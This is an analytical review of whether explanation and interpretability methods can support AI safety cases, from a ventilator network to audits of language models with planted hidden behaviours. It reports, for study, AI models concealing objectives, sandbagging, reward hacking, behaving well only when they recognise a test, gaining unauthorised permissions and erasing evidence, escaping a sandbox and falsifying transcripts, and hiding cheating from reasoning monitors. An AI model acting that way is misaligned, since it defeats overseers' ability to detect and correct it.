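| A deep network is a reasonable choice | AUC of 0.923, against 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree |
| The training data suit the purpose | An estimate of which training patients made a wrong prediction worse |
| The network uses clinically sensible factors | A ranking of features by importance, which clinicians reviewed |
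| Small changes do not flip the answer | Counterfactual examples for one patient |

Supporting the first claim requires only a comparison with readable models, not an explanation of the network's decisions. The performance gap is large enough to justify using the network. The other claims depend to some extent on explanations.

The researchers weren't sure whether the training data should include patients whose tube had to be put back in within 48 hours. They trained one network with these patients and one without, and chose a patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained without them was right. The researchers then estimated how each training example had affected the other network's error on that patient. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients whose tube had been put back in, so the researchers left all such patients out. This is a sensible use of an explanation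 in development, because it prompted a choice that ordinary tests could check. But it is weak evidence, since three out of 15 means little unless such patients were rare in the data.

The features ranked most important were how sedated the patient was, the oxygen setting, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures, all of which matter to doctors, while ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. Jia and colleagues treat this agreement with medical knowledge as support for the network, but it shows only that the ranking is plausible, not that it is faithful to the network. They explain why they chose the ranking method but don't measure how often its rankings are wrong. A ranking may also leave out the direction of an effect, so doctors could have approved "asthma" as an important factor in the old pneumonia model without learning that it lowered the predicted risk. Averaging importance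 over all patients can also hide a feature that matters a great deal for a few.

The counterfactual examples supported the claim of robustness for one patient. The smallest change found that flipped the answer altered five features, such as a pressure setting and the result of a breathing trial. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient isn't enough. Such a search is also better at proving fragility than robustness, because it might miss a smaller change.

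They conclude that explanation methods are valuable for safety assurance but "are not sufficient in themselves", and that the network would need further evidence, often including clinical trials.

### What certification experts expect

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people in German-speaking countries who knew about both certification and explainable AI. One expected explanation methods to have a medium to high impact, eight a medium impact, three low to medium, and three low.

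Their good experiences came mainly from development, where explanations had revealed an error in an image application, bias in a text application and, in another project, groups in the data that specialists found sensible. But some explanations were too complex for their users, some methods gave results that nobody could reproduce, and other methods missed patterns in the frequencies of a signal over time. Many teams used SHAP because it was free and easy to run, although they knew the criticisms of it and doubted its reliability.

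Two interviewees raised a problem specific to certification. Certifiers normally check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard and assume that the evidence is correct, but an explanation can be wrong even if the manufacturer is honest and careful. Either manufacturers would have to guarantee their explanations, which Fresz and colleagues think they can hardly do at present, or certifiers would have to learn to examine how each explanation was produced. One of the two interviewees thought explanations would become truly relevant only with guarantees. Almost all the interviewees agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies.

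### Weighing the York analysis against the interviews

Both sources support using explanations in development, but not as a safety case on their own. They differ on whether an explanation should count as one piece of evidence among several. Jia and colleagues would include it if clinicians find it sensible. Some of the interviewees would also allow it as a small addition to tests and formal checks, while others see little point in including it.

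Neither source is strong evidence about outcomes. The York network had never run in a hospital, and the researchers drew their 15 interviewees from their own professional contacts. But the objection about incorrect evidence doesn't depend on how many experts share it, and the experiments with planted shortcuts support it. If a heat map highlights a tag almost as strongly when the network ignores it as when the network uses it, a certifier cannot accept the map without further checks. The sceptics therefore have the better case on final approval, at least for methods whose error rates nobody has measured.

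Explanations are still useful in a safety case, because they can help reveal a fault more easily than they can help show that a system is safe. If a heat map suggests that the canister network relies on red labels, staff can paint over the labels and test the network again. If it then fails, the test has confirmed the fault, regardless of how reliable the heat map was. A heat map that shows no problem doesn't point to a test like this, so its value as evidence depends entirely on how often the method misses flaws.

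The scrap site could measure how well the explanation method detects flaws before relying on a clean result. An outside team could train 28 networks and give 14 of them a hidden flaw, such as reliance on labels, lighting or marks on the belt. Analysts who don't know which networks are flawed would use the explanation method to sort them. If they identified all 28 correctly, the site could be 95% confident that the method finds at least 81% of such flaws, and equally confident that it raises false alarms for at most 19% of sound networks. Even if both rates were at those limits, a clean result would lower a 20% chance of a flaw to about 6%. If the analysts missed one flawed network, the lower limit on detection would fall to about 70%.

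The outside team should include some networks that failed in earlier trials for reasons discovered later, because planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. It should also keep a few kinds of flaw secret from the analysts until the end. Analysts who know that the flaw might be a red label will look for red labels, and they could test for that flaw by painting labels red, without using an explanation method.

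## How well explanation methods work on language models

Researchers have already run blind trials, like the one proposed for the scrap site, on language models with planted flaws. Methods that analyze a model's internals have done well in some of these trials and badly in others. Language models also write out reasoning before they answer, which analysts can test as a second kind of explanation.

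### Probes and sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. The simplest way to read them is a probe. To find out whether a model registers that a request is harmful, researchers could take these steps:

1. Collect a few thousand requests and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. Run them through the model and record the activations a at one layer.
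3. Fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·a + b is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones.
4. Check the scores on requests that played no part in the fitting.

A probe adds almost no compute to running the model, so it can serve as a runtime monitor. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating at its task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so an assessor would want somebody else to measure how often the probes miss reward hacking.

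A probe can find only what its labels describe. It can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe could probably recover the length of a request even if length had no effect on whether the model refused. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information.

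Sparse autoencoders need no labels. Researchers built them because single neurons are hard to interpret. A model seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current text. M is larger than the number of values in the activation, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, so most f's are zero. Researchers then look at the passages where a feature is strongest and give it a label, such as "legal language". Another language model often does the labelling.

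The sum of the features never matches the activation exactly, and nobody knows what the remainder contains. The features' labels are also guesses that can fail on new text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a refusal feature that researchers found in chat conversations but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. It also describes a hypothetical translation model in which one neuron makes "the doctor" masculine in Spanish. If every doctor in the examples is a man, the neuron might be responding to doctors, in which case the model is biased, or to men, in which case it may be correct. Researchers can't tell which from those examples.

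### Circuit tracing

A list of active features does not show how the model got from one to the next. Researchers who want to know that look for circuits, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes as substructures that carry out specific algorithmic functions. The best-known method comes from Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who published it in 2025:

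1. Train a substitute for part of the model, built from millions of features that people can label.
2. Run one prompt through both, and add corrections until the substitute gives the same output as the model.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word.
4. Delete the weak links and group features with similar meanings.
5. Suppress or swap a group in the original model, and check that the output changes as the diagram predicts.

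Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their diagram of the model's internal steps ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a heat map, because the diagram predicted the result of an experiment on the model itself.

The method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts tested. It holds the model's attention fixed, so it cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another. The corrections in step 2 are also unexplained by definition. Each diagram covers a single short prompt and can take hours to read, while an agent may produce hundreds of pages in an afternoon.

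Interventions can also mislead. Lee and colleagues list three common problems: changing a feature often alters several behaviours at once, the same change works on some inputs but fails on similar ones, and different features can appear to control the same behaviour.

### Readouts in plain language

Some newer methods skip the labelling and translate activations directly into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model they want to study to describe an activation in ordinary sentences, and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description scores highly if the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

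A description does not have to be true to get a good score. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out that a method could score well by repeating the text that produced the activation. In their tests on a small model, Qwen3-8B, descriptions became more useful on every measure early in training. Later, they became worse at revealing how the model solved maths problems, even as the rebuilt activations kept improving. The descriptions also contained many false claims. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones in a short final phase helped substantially, but doing so throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged.

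Another method, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find reasoning that did not appear in a model's output. The method relies on the average effect that a small change in the activations would have on what comes later, taken over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add mostly noise to the average. A version that discards much of this noise more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. An assessor would have to record which version they used, since the two can give different readouts from the same activations.

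### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

In 2025, several groups compared sparse autoencoders with simpler alternatives and got disappointing results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 113 classification tasks, including tasks with little data, wrong labels or test cases unlike the training cases. Probes built on the autoencoder's features sometimes beat probes on the raw activations, but gave no consistent advantage. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests, ordinary probes generalised better to unfamiliar requests than sparse autoencoder methods did, and the team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders.

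*AxBench*, by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared methods for making a model bring a given concept into its answers and for detecting a concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt, a black-box method, worked better than any method that altered the activations. The best detection method was to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

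All these tests started with a concept that somebody had already named, so they did not test the main appeal of sparse autoencoders, that analysts might notice a feature they had not thought to look for. Audits of models with hidden behaviour test this more fairly.

### The 2025 blind audit

In the Anthropic audit described earlier, only the three teams with the model's weights and training data found its hidden objective. Marks and colleagues had planted that objective by training the model on invented documents about flaws in the scoring systems that developers use to train language models. One supposed flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model learned to exploit these flaws, including some it had only read about, and the researchers trained it to conceal this.

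The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts, so the result does not show that reading the model's internals was necessary. Three successes in three attempts are also consistent with a true success rate of only 37%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since reported that automated investigators given their plain-language readouts did better than other investigators on an intentionally misaligned model, and could succeed without its training data. This is better evidence that access to the internals helps, although this model had also been deliberately altered.

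### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons on a much larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder or a stronger method, which gave 56 models.

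An investigator, also a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5), could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It did this 16 times for each model and tool.

With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box tools, in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts. In the most successful, the model continued a piece of raw text outside the usual chat format, and the success rate rose to 58.0%. The other two reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Five internal tools did less well, and their average effect depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model:

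| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Effect of internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | About 7 points better than chat alone |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Less than 1 point of difference |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

A tool can make an investigator less successful by sending it after false leads. One internal tool altered the activations to make models more honest, but the models often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they did help to uncover one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation. On one version of the model with that behaviour, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. With sparse autoencoders, features related to AI governance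 prompted it to ask about policy, and it succeeded in 8. With two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15.

Black-box methods therefore did best in this contest, though they included some that the public usually can't use. Having a model continue raw text or choosing the first words of its response doesn't require access to the weights, but the developer has to allow it.

Even the best result would be weak support for a safety case. If a fifth of models had a hidden flaw and an audit found 58% of these flaws with no false alarms, a clean audit would lower the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 9.5%. Assuming no false alarms is generous, because every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how often an investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none.

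### When some of the models are innocent

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could tell which models were sandbagging. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability, which could hide a dangerous skill. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Another team, which did not know which two, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes. It correctly identified one sandbagging model, missed the other, and wrongly flagged the three that did not sandbag.

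In a second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They classified two of the five models correctly, but would have classified three correctly by labelling them all benign.

The probes were more informative than the black-box checks, and they correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks. But they also raised false alarms on models that were not sandbagging, and the investigators found it hard to know when to trust the probes. The most useful technique was training a model on a single correct answer to a test question, which does not explain the model's behavior. After this training, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability. Models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved too, so the technique is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removing it is enough for a test of dangerous abilities, because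 the testers mainly need to know what the model can do.

Five models are too few to estimate an error rate reliably. The sandbagging models may also have been unusually hard to detect, because people trained them specifically to defeat the investigators.

### Flaws that nobody planted

A planted flaw can be harder to find than a natural one if its makers train the model to hide it. It can also be much easier to find, because training a model narrowly on one odd behaviour tends to leave traces in its activations. For example, the activations may represent a secret word even during an unrelated conversation. An analyst can find many planted flaws by looking for whatever seems out of place.

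In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools that examine a model's internals on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, they asked the model Gemma 3 27B to explain some animation code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 attempts Gemma said the range was 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had misled it.

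They automated this kind of investigation and collected thousands of examples. They then gave a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the behaviour would change. They counted a prompt change as having an effect if it shifted the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the shift was at most 15 points. Sometimes Opus could also use one of three tools that read the other model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a plain-language readout or a model trained to answer questions about activations.

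None of the tools improved Opus's predictions. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after another model had spent a night trying to improve how the tools were used. The tools sometimes helped Opus, but misled it about as often. The readouts usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among changes that did affect behaviour, the plain-language readout stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the same problem in its title.

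This is probably the most important negative result for safety cases, because natural flaws are the ones an assessor most needs to find. But it doesn't cover tools that intervene on the model, such as the swap of Texas for California. The researchers excluded them because an intervention comes close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. The result also comes from a setting where analysts don't need internal tools, because they can edit the prompt and try again. Karvonen and colleagues report that a complete investigation by experiment costs only one or two dollars.

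Internal tools would be more valuable for questions that no simple experiment can answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues treat their result as a bad sign for such cases. This seems right, although the result does not prove that the tools fail there.

### Internal analysis before release

Laboratories already use these tools on such questions. The first prominent case was Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says the model looked well aligned in Anthropic's tests partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representations linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved more often. Black-box testing alone had given too favourable a picture. But suppressing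 activations can disturb a model in other ways, as the false confessions in AuditBench show, so researchers also need to compare the results with those of unrelated changes of the same size.

Several audits in 2026 used plain-language readouts:

- In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings with other methods.
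- During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, according to Bazzani and Mossing, they indicated that the model was reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned.
- An early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain permissions it should not have had and then removed the evidence. The readouts described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

In the first two cases, internal access revealed silent reasoning that black-box methods could not have found in the model's output. The accuracy of the readouts is much harder to judge, because nobody has an independent record of what the model was representing. In the Mythos case, the removal of evidence was visible in the model's actions and would have justified an alarm whatever motive the readouts indicated.

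Anthropic seems to recognise the problem, as Karvonen and colleagues note that its reports on Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 mostly hedge such findings. They re-examined four published cases in which readouts had suggested why a model misbehaved. In one, a model answered an English question in Russian because somebody had translated the questions in its training data but not the answers. A language model could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. These examples do not show that readouts find causes nobody would otherwise consider, though readouts may still save time.

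### What models disclose in their reasoning

A model's written reasoning is the easiest explanation to obtain and requires no access to its activations. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the faithfulness of this reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, it had evidently used the hint, and a faithful account should have mentioned it.

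"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" tested whether models mention a hint in their written reasoning when they have used it to answer a question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For hints that involved misconduct, such as answers obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 20% and 29%. Explanations that left out the hint were often longer than those that mentioned it. The researchers also trained models in settings where following a planted clue to a wrong answer earned points. The models learned to exploit the clue almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

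In one case, circuit tracing showed directly that a model's explanation of its arithmetic did not match its computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the approximate sum along one path and computing the last digit along another. When researchers asked how it had done this, its answer described the school method of carrying the one.

These experiments may understate how useful written reasoning is for safety. A model can use a hint without mentioning it because using the hint takes no work. A long plan to break into a computer system is harder to carry out without intermediate steps, which often appear in the text. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor that read an agent's reasoning caught 95% of certain kinds of cheating on programming tasks, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. But when they trained the agent to avoid reasoning that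 the monitor flagged, it learned to keep cheating but hide its intent.

An incident in July 2026 shows both the use and the weakness of such records. Agents working on a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said its usual reasoning monitor, which was not running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). METR and Redwood Research later investigated the incident using about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. METR could not question the main model involved, and its report does not mention analysing the model's activations.

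Written reasoning also seems to be becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Developers could train models to explain themselves better. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on kinds of prompt they had not trained on. They predicted their behaviour about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversation. But a different model trained on the same examples did just as well, so the self-explanations showed no sign of using internal information that an outsider couldn't infer. Training on full written explanations had mixed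 results, and sometimes produced confident, specific claims that were wrong.

### When the methods will be good enough

The best-known optimistic forecast is Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025. Amodei compared the goal of interpretability to a brain scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He was highly confident that the field would reach this goal within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the target of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also warned that very powerful AI might arrive first.

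Neel Nanda replied to hopes of this kind a month later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argues, roughly, that current methods leave unexplained errors, that failing to find deception does not prove there is none, and that these problems will probably remain as models become more capable. He does not think black-box methods are reliable enough either, and wants developers to use them alongside interpretability as a separate layer of defence. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team had moved away from reverse-engineering whole models and now works on specific safety problems where it can measure progress.

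The evidence so far supports Nanda's view on reliability. Amodei's target date is close, and the best result in AuditBench was 58%, from a tool that doesn't read activations. AuditBench and the study of natural behaviour used fairly small public models, and Anthropic may have better tools for its own models. But those tools can't support a safety case until somebody outside the company can test them. It is too early to judge the longer forecast.

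Lee and colleagues argue that such tests should require an interpretation to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For example, a developer might claim that a certain feature makes a model refuse requests for help with weapons. If the claim is right, suppressing the feature should reduce those refusals without changing other behaviour. Another team that repeats the analysis should find the same feature, and it should work in long documents as well as in chat. Its strength should also predict which untested requests the model will fail to refuse. Few published interpretations meet all these requirements. Prediction would be especially useful for assurance because it would extend knowledge beyond the cases that testers have tried.

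Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They see a role for methods that examine a model's internals alongside behavioural tests, but say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures. They warn that a partial or mistaken understanding can create false confidence. False confidence could be worse for a safety case than having no explanation, because a site that knows it has no explanation will keep its other safeguards.

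Anthropic's priorities have changed since Amodei's forecast. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring for misconduct that models do not put into words and finding the causes of bad behaviour afterwards. Lindsey's main reason is that black-box monitoring may soon catch less. That makes better internal methods more urgent but does not show that they work. If written reasoning deteriorates before these methods improve, developers will have less insight into their models than they have now.
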